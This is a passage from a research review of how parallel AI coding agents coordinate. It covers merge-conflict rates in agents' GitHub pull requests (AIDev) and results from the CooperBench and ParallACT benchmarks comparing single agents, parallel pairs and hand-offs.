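In *Don't Touch My Code!* (2011), Bird and colleagues at Microsoft looked at ownership more directly. They defined a minor contributor to a component as someone who had made less than 5% of the changes to it. In Windows Vista, the number of minor contributors to a component correlated with its failures before release at 0.86, compared with 0.75 for the component's size. Many minor contributors were major contributors to another component that depended on the one they had edited, so they were changing other people's code to get their own work done. However, the total number of contributors correlated with failures at 0.84, which makes it hard to separate weak ownership from a large team. In Windows 7, the correlation between minor contributors and failures after release was only about 0.25.

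In open-source projects, Gote and colleagues found that teams whose members more often edited other people's code were less productive. They cite an earlier study, *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019), for the same pattern in individual developers. The evidence linking newcomers to bugs is weaker. Hoess and colleagues repeated a five-project study that had found more bugs in modules with more activity by newcomers from outside the project, and the finding held with only one of the four programs they used to extract the data.

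### What should carry over to agents

Some of Brooks's premises fit agents poorly. An agent can read the relevant files in minutes, and no colleague has to stop work to teach it. A user can start ten agents for an afternoon and then stop them, so making the team too large costs much less than hiring too many people. If two agents do the same job, the user can keep the better result. But each session starts afresh, so agents may have to learn the same project many times, while an employee learns most of it once. Agents that run on the same model probably also differ less in ability than people do. If exceptional individuals explain why some larger teams produced more per person, teams of these agents would gain less from growing.

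The other premises seem to apply to any kind of worker. A step that needs another step's result has to wait for it, and two parts of a program need a common interface whoever writes them.

Communication among agents should therefore grow faster than their number unless the work is modular. An orchestrator can reduce the links to one per agent, but it then has to read every agent's reports, and its context window limits how much it can take in. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tried a similar arrangement, with specialised agents that communicate mainly through a coordinator. On five web-development tasks, their system completed an average of 86% of the required functions, compared with 82% for Claude Code, and took about a third longer. Five tasks are too few to tell whether the coordinator helped. Counting the messages agents send in teams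 of different sizes would test the predicted growth in communication more directly.

The returns to adding agents should also shrink, and at some point they could turn negative. Research on people supports the first prediction much better than the second. Wu and colleagues gave the same tasks to teams of 1 to 32 agents and counted tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The number of tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members, which the researchers call the empirical optimum, and then rose. But total token use kept rising with team size, and this part of the study did not measure whether larger teams built better programs. A team of eight may use the fewest tokens per agent and still waste money if one agent could have done the job. Experiments in which parallel subagents build whole programs are a better test because researchers can compare the finished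 work.

Failures should be concentrated at interfaces that nobody is responsible for. This problem could be worse for agents than for people, because the session that wrote a module may have ended by the time another agent changes something the module depends on. Two agents can also finish their tasks and pass their own tests when neither task covers the interface between their parts. Making one agent or person responsible for each interface should prevent more failures than adding instructions about the parts. If the prediction is wrong, failures will be about as common inside the assigned parts as at the interfaces between them.

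## Conflicts among agents' pull requests on GitHub

Most of the field evidence on conflicts between coding agents comes from one collection of pull requests. In *AIDev*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) gathered 932,791 requests that five agents had opened on GitHub by 1 August 2025. Other researchers have since used the collection to measure how often requests conflict. Merging two open requests from the same agent product produced a textual conflict in about 20% of pairs, and merging individual requests with the main code produced one in about 28% of the requests tested.

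### What the data contain

The five agents are OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, but the other three use the account of the developer who launched them (Russo, 2026, *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*). Researchers recognise those requests by traces such as branch names and attribution messages, but developers can remove these, so AIDev misses some agents' work. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a check that found an agent's identifier in 5% of the requests AIDev labels as human.

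Most conflict studies use a subset of AIDev with 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories. Each repository has more than 100 stars, which are roughly like bookmarks from GitHub users. Codex opened 65% of these requests. AIDev doesn't include the agents' sessions, as *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) points out, so it can't show what information an agent had about other open requests.

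Xu and colleagues found that 79.4% of the requests in this smaller part of the collection were open at the same time as another. Only 0.5% of the overlapping pairs came from different products. The overlaps were concentrated in busy projects. Only 40.2% of the repositories had any, and ten accounted for 91.4% of the pairs.

Counting pull requests that are open at the same time only loosely measures how much agents work in parallel. A request stays open until somebody merges or closes it, so a forgotten request overlaps with every later one in its repository. Russo found that developers or bots merged 57.7% of the successful requests within six minutes. Many overlaps may therefore be between a request that was merged within minutes and one that had been open for weeks.

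### Merging pairs of open requests

To measure conflicts, Xu and colleagues chose 747 overlapping pairs. They took one same-product pair from each of 625 repositories, and one mixed pair from each of the 122 repositories that had any. For each pair, they downloaded the latest commit of both requests, found the common ancestor and ran Git's three-way merge. They could not test 31 pairs, mostly because somebody had deleted the commits. The other 716 gave these results:

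| Pair | Pairs tested | Textual conflicts | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same product | 601 | 119 | 19.8% | 16.8% to 23.2% |
| Different products | 115 | 48 | 41.7% | 33.1% to 50.9% |

Because the test used the latest commits, it would count a pair as clean if a developer had already fixed the conflict by updating one of the branches. The share of pairs that conflicted at some point may be higher than measured.

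The 167 conflicting pairs had 1,646 conflicted files. In 57.6% of the conflicts Git reported, both requests had edited the same part of a file. In 26.8%, one had edited a file that the other had deleted, and in 15.1%, both had created a file with the same name but different contents. Xu and colleagues interpret the last two types as a sign that uncoordinated agents disagree about which files should exist. But the pairs averaged about ten conflicted files each, so a few pairs with many conflicted files could account for much of the total for these two types. For example, an agent that deletes a folder could conflict with another agent's edits to dozens of files.

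The split by file type also depends on whether files or pairs of pull requests are counted. Source code made up 84.4% of the conflicted files, while lists of the outside packages a program needs made up 3.9%. Among conflicting pairs, 66.5% had a conflict in source code and 19.2% had one in a package list.

### Conflicts with code that neither agent wrote

In October 2026, the same three researchers, Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, published a closer study of these pairs, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*. They found that in 79 of the 167 conflicts, the two pull requests had not edited any of the same files.

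Two agents' branches can conflict over a line that only one of the agents edited if the branches started at different times. Suppose agent A starts from Monday's main code and changes the booking fee. On Wednesday a colleague merges a different change to the same line. On Thursday agent B starts from the updated main code and edits only the seat labels, in another file. The common ancestor of the two branches is Monday's code, and B's branch includes the colleague's change. Git therefore reports a conflict over the booking fee, which B never touched.

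The researchers tried to apply only the two agents' own edits to the common ancestor and merge the results. They could apply the edits for 48 of the 79 pairs, and all 48 merged cleanly. Edits to different files are expected to merge, so this mainly confirms that the conflicts came from other changes in the branches' histories. Someone still has to resolve such a conflict, but telling one agent what the other is doing wouldn't prevent it. The agent would need to update its branch. Of the 715 pairs with complete file lists, only 88 (12%) both conflicted and had a file in common.

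### Do different products conflict more?

The two groups came from largely different repositories, which may explain some of the gap between 19.8% and 41.7%. A project that attracts several products may also have more people working on the same files.

Subramanian and colleagues therefore compared the two kinds of pair within the 60 repositories that had a testable pair of each. The same-product pair conflicted in 17 of them (28%) and the mixed pair in 26 (43%). In 15 repositories only the mixed pair conflicted, and in 6 only the same-product pair did. If mixing products made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time (p = 0.078), above the usual 5% threshold. The researchers also predicted the conflict rate for mixed pairs solely from how often each product conflicts with itself. The prediction was 37.4%, close to the 41.7% they observed. They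 no longer claim that mixing products raises the conflict rate.

Twenty-one informative repositories are too few to rule out a real difference. Any such difference may come from the developers rather than the products. Two products in one repository may often mean two developers who haven't discussed their plans, while one developer who launches several Codex sessions can give them separate tasks.

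### Merging each request with the main code

In *AGENTICFLICT*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) tested 107,026 pull requests from the full AIDev collection by merging each with its target branch. They found textual conflicts in 29,609 (27.67%). The typical conflict was fairly small, with a median of two files, but the average conflicting request had 11 separate passages to resolve.

However, the study left out merged requests, because merging removes the conflict markers that the researchers wanted to collect. The remaining requests are the ones most likely to conflict. Some may have failed because of a conflict, and others conflicted because nobody had touched them for months. The researchers tested open requests against the current main code and downloaded AIDev in January 2026, so any request still open had been waiting at least five months.

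This selection could change the result a lot. The study started with 142,652 unmerged requests, about 15% of the collection. If 27.67% of those conflicted and no others ever did, the rate for all requests would be about 4%. The true share that conflicted at some point is probably between 4% and 28%.

The rates also differed by product, from 15% for Copilot to 32% for Codex. This is weak evidence that Codex writes more conflict-prone changes, because most repositories receive pull requests from only one product, so the difference could come from the repositories.

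The conflict rate rose from about 10% for requests that changed around two lines to 30% for those that changed around 25, then levelled off. The levelling off fits the finding that the size of human programmers' changes predicts conflicts poorly. The amount of shared code seems to predict them better. Subramanian and colleagues also tested 5,936 pairs of merged requests that had edited at least one source file in common. Overall, 21.1% conflicted, but the rate was 5% for pairs that shared one source file and 24% for pairs that shared six or more.

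### Ten open requests

The data don't support using the 19.8% pairwise conflict rate to estimate that ten open requests, which form 45 pairs, would have about nine conflicts.

Xu and colleagues tested one same-product pair per repository, so 19.8% describes a typical repository rather than a typical pair. If every pair conflicted in a fifth of repositories and no pair did in the rest, sampling one pair from each would still give a rate of about 20%, but a project with ten open requests (45 pairs) would have either 45 conflicts or none. Real repositories are less extreme but still differ. Russo estimates that 18% of the variation in whether a request conflicts with the main code lies between repositories, even after accounting for the product, the size of the change and several features of the repository.

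A repository with ten open requests is also busier than most, and work there might be divided better or worse. Subramanian and colleagues found that only 7.4% of 577,045 overlapping pairs had any file in common. At that rate, about three of the 45 pairs would share a file. If a fifth of those conflicted, there would be fewer than one direct conflict instead of nine. This estimate isn't reliable either, because a few very busy repositories supply most of the pairs, and it leaves out conflicts caused by old branches.

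The number of conflicting pairs can differ from the number of repairs needed. Suppose one of ten pull requests reorganises the program and conflicts with the other nine, which are compatible with each other. There are nine conflicting pairs regardless of merge order. If the reorganisation merges first, all nine others need repair. If it merges last, it is the only one that needs repair, although that repair may be hard.

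Instead of relying on these estimates, a project can test its own pull requests for conflicts. In Subramanian and colleagues' logs, the median trial merge took 0.02 seconds, so checking all 45 pairs would take about a second once the code had been downloaded.

### Comparison with human programmers

The 19.8% rate is close to the 19.3% that Brindescu and colleagues found for human merges, but the samples are very different. Brindescu and colleagues studied merges that people actually made, some of which combined weeks of work. Xu and colleagues merged pairs of pull requests whether or not anyone had accepted them, and Ogenrwot and Businge tested only pull requests that nobody had merged.

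The 21.1% conflict rate for pairs of merged requests is a closer comparison, because developers accepted both changes. But every pair shared a source file, which should make conflicts more likely than in an ordinary merge. A fair comparison would run the same test on agents' and people's requests from the same repositories and months. Russo compared waiting times and rejections this way but had no human figures for conflicts. Ogenrwot and Businge list the conflict comparison as future work.

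It is therefore unclear whether an agent's change is more likely to conflict than a person's. Agents could still cause more conflicts in total by opening more pull requests.

### What textual conflicts cost

Many textual conflicts are easy to fix, so counting them may exaggerate the work they cause. In a pilot with 162 conflicts, Subramanian and colleagues compared 1,469 conflicted passages with the code that developers finally kept. Keeping the later request's version matched the final code for 49.6% of passages, keeping the earlier one for 28.4% and keeping both for 12.8%. At least one of these three choices matched for 76.2% of passages, but somebody still has to pick the right one. The pilot's conflicts also averaged about ten passages each, and many may therefore include at least one passage that needs new code.

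Conflicts also seem to be a rare reason for rejecting a pull request. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, read the discussions of 654 rejected requests. Conflicts needing significant manual work were the main reason for rejection in only four of the agents' rejected requests (0.7%) and one of the humans' (0.9%). About two-thirds of all the rejections came with no explanation.

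However, a trial merge doesn't build or run the program, so it detects only textual conflicts. In the studies of human programmers, between 9% and a third of clean merges failed. If clean merges of agents' work failed as often, another 7% to 27% of same-product pairs would fail without any textual conflict. The lower end seems more likely for pull requests that people have reviewed, where semantic conflicts appear to be very rare.

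Much of the duplicated work also causes no textual conflict. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 600 unmerged agent pull requests and classified 142 (23%) as duplicates of another request, which Git won't necessarily report as conflicts. Subramanian and colleagues found that 79.6% of 6,945 pairs of requests with nearly identical titles had no file in common, though some of these pairs may have been similar tasks in different parts of a program.

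Some of this duplication may be deliberate, and human programmers duplicate work too. In the sample that Nakashima and colleagues read, another solution had replaced 15.6% of the rejected pull requests from humans and 9.2% of those from agents.

### How old the agents are

The pull requests in these studies date from December 2024 to July 2025, so all the conflict rates describe agents that are now well over a year old. The mix of products has also changed. Claude Code opened only 459 of the 33,596 pull requests. In a later sample of 1,226 repositories, covering June 2025 to August 2026, Horikawa and colleagues identified 141,034 commits by Claude Code and about 29,000 by Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules combined. They could not identify commits by Codex, so the sample doesn't show whether Claude Code has overtaken it.

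Newer agents write better code, but this may not reduce textual conflicts much, because two good changes to the same line still conflict. The conflict rate may depend more on how people divide the work and how often agents update their branches. Researchers could now check this, because a newer version of AIDev includes data up to 31 March 2026.

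## CooperBench: two agents adding two features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents knew about each other's work and whether their merged programs behaved correctly, neither of which the GitHub data show. In each of its 652 programming tasks, two agents added one feature each to the same program, and the researchers merged and tested the result. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both features worked in about a quarter of the tasks when a pair of agents split the work, and in nearly half when a single agent added both.

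### One task from start to score

The tasks come from 12 open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. The researchers started from 34 real pull requests and wrote related features for each, producing 34 pools of 2 to 12 features. Any two features in a pool make a task, so a pool of six gives 15 tasks. For each pool, the researchers also wrote a combined solution that passes all the tests, so the features are known to be compatible. But they chose features that touch the same code, and in 77.3% of the tasks, the two features' reference solutions conflict.

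One task uses Jinja, a Python library that fills in templates for web pages. Its `groupby` function sorts items into groups, such as users by city. Agent A has to add an option called `case_sensitive`, which decides whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities. Agent B has to add `reverse`, which lists the groups in descending order. Both options belong at the top of the same function, which should end up like this (simplified):

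```
def sync_do_groupby(
    environment, value, attribute, default=None,
    case_sensitive=False,    # agent A's feature
    reverse=False,           # agent B's feature
):
```

Each agent works in its own isolated environment, with the same version of Jinja and a description of its own feature. It can't see the tests, the other agent's files or the other feature's description. It can take up to 100 actions, such as editing a file, running a command or sending a message. Messages appear in the other agent's next prompt. The instructions warn both agents that their branches will have to merge, and tell them to avoid conflicts by agreeing on who edits which lines.

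In this run, A and B exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, almost all about where to edit. A mentioned that `case_sensitive` should be off by default, as in Jinja's sorting function, but B never confirmed this. To prevent a merge conflict, B put both options into its own copy of the function. It then told A that `case_sensitive` was on by default.

When both agents have finished, the researchers merge their code with Git. If the result doesn't pass the tests, they try a merge that keeps both sides' lines wherever they conflict. If that fails too, a small language model tries to resolve the conflict. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features. A and B failed, which Khatua and colleagues attribute to the disagreement about the default.

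### Success alone and in pairs

The coordination gap is the difference in success between one agent given all the tasks and several agents given one each. All five models in the study had one:

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 61% |
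| Qwen3-Coder | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 38% |
| Qwen3 | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 27% |
| All five | 1,039 (32%) | 558 (17%) | 46% |

The single agent also had to pass both sets of tests, so the extra difficulty of two features doesn't by itself explain the gap. The pairs even had an advantage, because each agent had its own limit of 100 actions.

The abstract of *CooperBench* puts the drop at 30% on average, while the main text puts it at around 50% for the leading models. The counts in the table are closer to the second figure, with pairs succeeding 46% less often than single agents across all five models. The average of the five models' drops is 43%, and the researchers' summary measure, which weights each difficulty level equally, gives 41%. The 30% isn't a drop in percentage points either, since that averages about 15. An abstract for a workshop version repeats the 30%, but in the revised paper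 for an October 2026 conference, Khatua and colleagues changed it to "at least 30%", which fits the counts. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), Diyi Yang, the study's senior author, describes the loss as "nearly half", which is a good summary.

The gap was largest for tasks of medium difficulty. This is partly because the researchers measured difficulty by how many of the models had solved the task alone. If no model solved a task alone, the pairs could not do worse, so the gap for the hardest tasks had to be close to zero. The small gap for the easiest tasks is more informative. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents with an easy feature to write can put more effort into coordinating.

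### Where to edit and what the code should do

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, which were split about equally between plans, questions and updates. To test whether this helped, the researchers also ran the tasks without the message tool. Messages reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models, but no model's final success rate changed significantly.

However, this result depends on how the researchers merged the code:

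| Model | Messages | Success with an ordinary Git merge | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 13.9% | 27.9% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 20.4% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 12.3% | 27.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 16.7% | 25.9% |

With an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs that could send messages succeeded about 1.5 times as often as pairs that couldn't. The advantage disappeared when the researchers also tried resolving conflicts by keeping both sides' lines. That method works well when two agents have each added an option on a separate line, which may be why it fixed the merges of so many pairs that hadn't communicated. In a project that doesn't resolve conflicts automatically, messages between agents like these could save people some work. MiniMax-M2 and Qwen3-Coder did slightly worse with messages, even with an ordinary merge.

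Khatua and colleagues explain the results by distinguishing spatial coordination (agreeing where to edit) from semantic coordination (agreeing what the code should do). The Jinja agents achieved only spatial coordination. Merge conflicts are mostly spatial, so agents can avoid them by exchanging line numbers. But this doesn't prevent semantic conflicts, such as those caused by different assumptions about a default value or the order of two steps.

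Runs whose first message contained a plan had merge conflicts less often than other runs (29.4% compared with 51.5%). This difference appeared at seven of the eight difficulty levels. Messages were also more specific in runs without conflicts, which averaged 32.6 mentions of line numbers, compared with 22.5 in runs with conflicts. The runs without conflicts had about two plans for every question, compared with 1.3 in the runs with conflicts.

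This fits the prediction from research on human programmers that warnings help when they arrive before the edit. But the researchers didn't assign some agents to plan and others not to, so the plans may not have caused the whole difference. An agent that starts with a clear plan may also have an easier feature to add, or understand the code better.

The instructions may also be part of why agents neglected semantic coordination. They told agents several times to agree on exact line ranges, but never on names, default values or behaviour. Khatua and colleagues report that rewriting the instructions brought only marginal improvements and conclude that wording isn't the main problem. However, the changes they describe were mostly meant to prevent merge conflicts. Instructions that made each agent list the options and defaults it was adding would better test whether agents can coordinate semantically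 when told to.

### What successful pairs did

In some of the successful runs, Khatua and colleagues found three kinds of coordination that were largely absent from the failures.

In **role division**, the agents agree on who does which part of the work. It worked when both agents confirmed the division, since an agent may miss or misunderstand an announcement it doesn't have to answer. Because CooperBench tests only the merged program, the agents didn't have to keep to the original assignment. One agent could write the overlapping parts of both features while the other wrote the rest.

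**Resource division** means the agents divide up files or ranges of lines. The useful agreements were precise enough to rule out overlapping edits. For example, an agent can plan around its partner's promise to stay out of lines 1161 to 1230, but a promise to "be careful with the filters" is too vague to plan around.

**Negotiation** means that the agents compare ways of doing the work and settle on one before they start. In effective negotiations, one agent offered complete alternatives that specified what each of them would do. In the Jinja task, A could have asked B to choose whether A would add both options, with `case_sensitive` off by default, or add only `case_sensitive` and leave `reverse` to B.

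Agents did these things without being specifically told to, which suggests that they had the ability but used it unreliably. The researchers describe all three behaviours as rare but don't report how often each occurred. They found the behaviours by looking at successful runs, so it isn't clear how much these raise the chance of success.

### Three and four agents

In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks from three of the task sets, Khatua and colleagues increased the number of agents. The success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

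Pairs of agents succeeded more than twice as often on these tasks as pairs using any model did on the full benchmark, so these tasks must have been unusually easy. None of the three percentages works out to a whole number of tasks out of 46, so teams of different sizes may have had different numbers of tasks.

Larger teams may also have had more to do, since a team of four has four features to get right if every agent adds one. If each feature works independently, a success rate of 68.6% for two features means that each works about 83% of the time, so three features would all work 57% of the time and four would all work 47%. The measured rates are lower, which suggests that adding agents did make coordination harder. Testing a single agent on three or four features would be a better comparison, because it would show how much of the decline comes from the extra work.

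### Newer models

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in 2025. In May 2026 the benchmark's developers, CooperBench (2026), published results for GPT-5.5 running in Codex. This time, the two agents shared a Git repository and could fetch each other's code:

| Arrangement | Joint success | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, both features | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Two agents, shared Git | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
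| Two agents, one of them the lead | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

The gap between one agent and an ordinary pair had shrunk from 20 percentage points with GPT-5 to 5 with the newer model. The newer model may coordinate better, but the developers had also changed the agent program and let the agents share code. The program seems to affect the size of the gap. On a sample of 50 tasks, single GPT-5.5 agents in Codex solved 27 and pairs solved 25. In mini-SWE-agent, a different agent program, single agents solved 28 of 50 and pairs solved 20 of 48.

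Sharing code also changed how pairs succeeded. Only 13% of pairs produced two different versions that merged cleanly. In 32%, both agents submitted identical code, and in 56% the versions conflicted, in which case the developers tested only the first agent's version. Since 51% of pairs succeeded, in most successes one agent must have already combined both features in its version. But some pairs copied from each other until both had the same feature and the other was lost.

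In the third arrangement, the lead was responsible for combining the code, and the agents had a shared task list and scratchpad. These teams did better than a single agent, but the lead typically worked for about two minutes after the other agent had finished. On a sample of 50 tasks, teams with all the shared tools solved 31. Teams without the scratchpad solved 15 of 46, and teams without the task list solved 20 of 48.

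*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap for another newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. On 47 tasks, a single agent solved 26 and an ordinary pair solved 13. A pair using the Relic system, in which agents turn repeated problems into rules that the software enforces, solved 28. With so few tasks, the difference between 28 and 26 could be due to chance, but the difference between 26 and 13 is less likely to be. Better models have therefore not reliably closed the gap, although GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are no longer the newest.

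Du and colleagues also judged 183 of the 652 tasks unfair or unclear, often because a test required something that the description didn't mention. In one feature, for example, the description called an option `compress` and the test called it `compression`. They had an interest in the outcome, because they were running their own system on the tasks and it compared better with its rivals once they had removed the 183. But the faulty tests don't explain the coordination gap. GPT-5.5 solved 51 of the 183 tasks as a single agent and 52 as a pair, so removing them widened the gap slightly, from 5 percentage points to 7.

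### Do the tasks favour a single agent?

The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines in 1.4 files. An agent that has read the code to add one feature already knows most of what it needs for the other, while two agents must each read the same code and then coordinate. A second agent should help more when a job is too large for one agent's context window. *TeamBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents with separate roles, found that teams help when single agents struggle and do harm when single agents already perform well.

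The tasks also overlap far more than most real work. Reference solutions conflict in 77.3% of CooperBench tasks, whereas Subramanian and colleagues found that only 7.4% of pairs of GitHub pull requests that overlapped in time had any file in common. CooperBench therefore tests how agents handle overlapping work. Its success rates shouldn't be used to estimate how often parallel agents fail in an ordinary project, where dividing the work sensibly would avoid much of the overlap.

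But two workers can divide these features between them. In the revised paper, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three. Coding ability doesn't explain the agents' failures either, since the best models still failed about half the time as pairs on tasks where each agent could write its own feature alone. The human comparison doesn't show that dividing such small tasks is worthwhile, since one developer might also have solved nine out of ten with less effort.

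The score also doesn't measure speed, which is a common reason for using several agents. These tasks were too small for a pair to save much time. In the GPT-5.5 results, the median pair finished only 24 seconds sooner than the median single agent, and the real saving was probably smaller because the computers were busier when the single agents ran. A pair could save much more time on a job that takes one agent several hours, and a somewhat lower success rate might then be acceptable if the tests catch the failures.

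## ParallACT: agents working for different people

CooperBench's instructions told both agents that they had a partner and that their branches would have to merge. Agents that work for different people may not know either of these things. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation with a benchmark called ParallACT, which gives two agents one request each for the same program, as if two people had written the requests independently. Pairs that worked in parallel without knowing about each other usually failed when their requests changed the same code. A second agent that started from the first agent's finished code did much better.

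### Why one planner can't take every request

An orchestrator can prevent conflicts by dividing a job before the agents start, but only if it has the whole job in advance. Different people make requests at different times, so one agent may be halfway through its work when someone else asks for an overlapping change. Mediratta and colleagues add that in a large codebase, an orchestrator would have to collect requests from thousands of people. At Uber, for example, more than 4,500 engineers use the same merge queue every day. Collecting their requests would delay everyone's work, and all of it would stop if the orchestrator failed.

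The planner would also need authority over everyone's agents. In an example from *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), an engineer named Alice has her agent fix a bug in the login code while another engineer, Bob, has his agent reorganise the same code. Neither engineer is in charge of the other's agent, so neither can settle a disagreement by giving an order. If they work for different organisations, they may not trust each other's agents, and each may need a record of who decided what. A single agent serving both engineers would have to arbitrate between their interests, as *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) points out.

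These arguments don't rule out planning altogether. Within one company, a manager can usually decide between two requests, and a planner only needs to consider the requests that overlap. But somebody would have to predict the overlaps before any agent had written code.

### Contradictory and complementary tasks

ParallACT has 155 tasks from 11 open-source projects. Request A comes from SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of programming tasks based on real projects. Request B is new and is designed to look like an unrelated request that happens to involve the same code.

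In the 85 contradictory tasks, both requests change the same code in ways that a mechanical merge can't combine. The name is slightly misleading, because one program can still satisfy both. An example comes from Ansible, a tool for managing computers, which has a function that checks whether a variable name is valid. Request A is to make its rules consistent between two versions of Python. Request B is to add an option that accepts dotted names such as `foo.bar`:

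```
def isidentifier(ident):                      # agent A: new rules
def isidentifier(ident, allow_dotted=False):  # agent B: new option, old rules
```

The solution is to keep B's option and apply A's rules to each part of a dotted name. When two Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on this task without knowing about each other, each agent's code passed its own tests, but Git reported a conflict. A single agent given both requests solved the task, as did agents using a hand-off.

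In the 70 complementary tasks, the two changes have to share an interface. One uses Vuls, a program that looks up devices in databases of known vulnerabilities. Request A is to make Vuls recognise a type of network switch and produce a standard label for the hardware. Request B is to choose the software labels according to the hardware label. With only A's change, the switch gets the wrong software label, and with only B's, it gets none. Agent B didn't know that Agent A was producing the hardware label, so it wrote its own code to produce one, which clashed with Agent A's.

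Each task also had to pass checks with reference solutions. A contradictory task was sound if it met five conditions:

1. The original program fails both requests' tests.
2. Each request's reference solution passes its own tests.
3. Applying the two solutions one after the other fails the combined tests.
4. Merging them with Git also fails.
5. A separate solution written for both requests passes.

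For a complementary task, each reference solution had to fail the integration test alone, and the two together had to pass it.

The third and fourth conditions partly determine the results. They select tasks in which two correct solutions don't merge, so agents that can't coordinate are likely to fail most of them. The results on how much awareness, messages and hand-offs help are more informative.

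### Parallel work compared with hand-offs

The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code on 85 of the tasks (50 contradictory and 35 complementary). They ran three open-weight models, which anyone can download, on all 155 tasks in both Claude Code and Codex, making six configurations. The table gives the joint success rate, with the token cost relative to a single agent in brackets. The cost counts output tokens more heavily because they are more expensive.

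| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight average, contradictory | Open-weight average, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, both requests | 62% (1.00) | 86% (1.00) | 60% (1.00) | 72% (1.00) |
| Hand-off from A to B | 54% (1.18) | 77% (1.12) | 60% (1.06) | 71% (0.96) |
| Four alternating turns | 50% (1.88) | 80% (1.49) | 52% (1.95) | 70% (1.73) |
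| Parallel, unaware | 16% (1.17) | 57% (1.14) | 19% (1.02) | 53% (1.05) |
| Parallel, aware | 26% (1.14) | 60% (1.21) | 19% (0.99) | 58% (1.04) |
| Parallel, messages | 20% (1.42) | 63% (1.43) | 24% (1.30) | 66% (1.18) |
| Parallel, synchronisation | 22% (1.63) | 71% (1.43) | 27% (1.52) | 64% (1.30) |
| Parallel, partner's request revealed | 56% (2.74) | 83% (1.31) | 48% (1.59) | 71% (1.24) |

The table can't be used to rank the models, because the tasks that Opus 4.8 skipped were harder. On the contradictory tasks that all the models attempted, single open-weight agents averaged 72%, compared with 62% for Opus 4.8.

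On contradictory tasks, a hand-off recovered most of what Opus 4.8 lost by working in parallel, and all of what the open-weight models lost on average. It cost about the same as parallel work. When cost is divided by success rate, each contradictory task that Opus 4.8 solved with a hand-off cost 2.2 times as much as one single-agent run, compared with 7.3 times for two agents unaware of each other. On complementary tasks, Opus 4.8's improvement from 57% to 77% could be due to chance because there were only 35 tasks (p = 0.065), but all six open-weight configurations improved significantly.

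Giving each agent a second turn cost much more and didn't help. The order mattered for the open-weight models, which solved 60% of contradictory tasks when A went first and 46% when B did. This may be because request B often adds something to existing code, as in the Ansible task. An agent that rewrites the code afterwards can easily remove the addition.

### Awareness, messages and synchronisation

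The agents in the "aware" condition knew that another agent was working on "a related requirement", but could not contact it. Knowing this made no difference to the open-weight models on contradictory tasks. On complementary tasks they improved from 53% to 58%. This improvement was significant when the researchers pooled all six configurations, but in only two of the six separately. Opus 4.8 improved on both kinds of task, but by no more than chance could explain.

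In the next two conditions, the agents could also exchange messages through a shared file. The "synchronisation" instructions told them to send a plan before they began, report each significant change, and read the other agent's messages before deciding on an interface. The open-weight models did slightly better in both conditions than with awareness alone. For Opus 4.8, neither condition was significantly better than awareness, and both cost more. With synchronisation, each contradictory task solved cost as much as 7.4 single-agent runs, about the same as for unaware agents.

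With synchronisation, Opus 4.8 did best when each agent had a separate inbox instead of the shared file. It solved 32% of contradictory tasks and 77% of complementary ones, at 2.23 and 1.39 times the cost of a single agent. The result for contradictory tasks was significantly better than for unaware agents (p = 0.04). However, this was the best of four messaging arrangements, so some of its advantage is probably luck. The inboxes also didn't help the open-weight models.

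### Revealing the partner's request

Agents with a message channel could fail because they don't find out what the other has to do, or because they can't coordinate even when they know. To separate these explanations, the researchers gave each agent the other's full request as well as the channel.

Opus 4.8 then solved 56% of contradictory tasks, compared with 32% in the best ordinary messaging condition. A single agent solved 62%, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.51). Missing information therefore seems to explain most of Opus 4.8's losses. The open-weight models were still 12 percentage points below a single agent, so they also had trouble using the information.

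But this condition changed more than what the agents knew about each other's requests. Unlike the ordinary messaging instructions, its instructions also explained that both sets of changes would be merged and that both requirements had to hold afterwards. The agents could also use a command that waited up to 90 seconds for a message. Any of these differences could have helped. Agents with an ordinary channel could also have shared their requests by copying them into their first messages.

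The agents also divided the work more clearly. In 85% of the contradictory conversations, they agreed on who would edit the contested code, and merge conflicts fell from about two-thirds of runs to less than a fifth. When they chose an owner, 61% of runs succeeded, compared with 29% when they didn't. In 15% of runs, one agent withdrew and contributed little while the other did both tasks, which may be sensible when the tasks are small.

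### Why access to tests didn't fix the parallel runs

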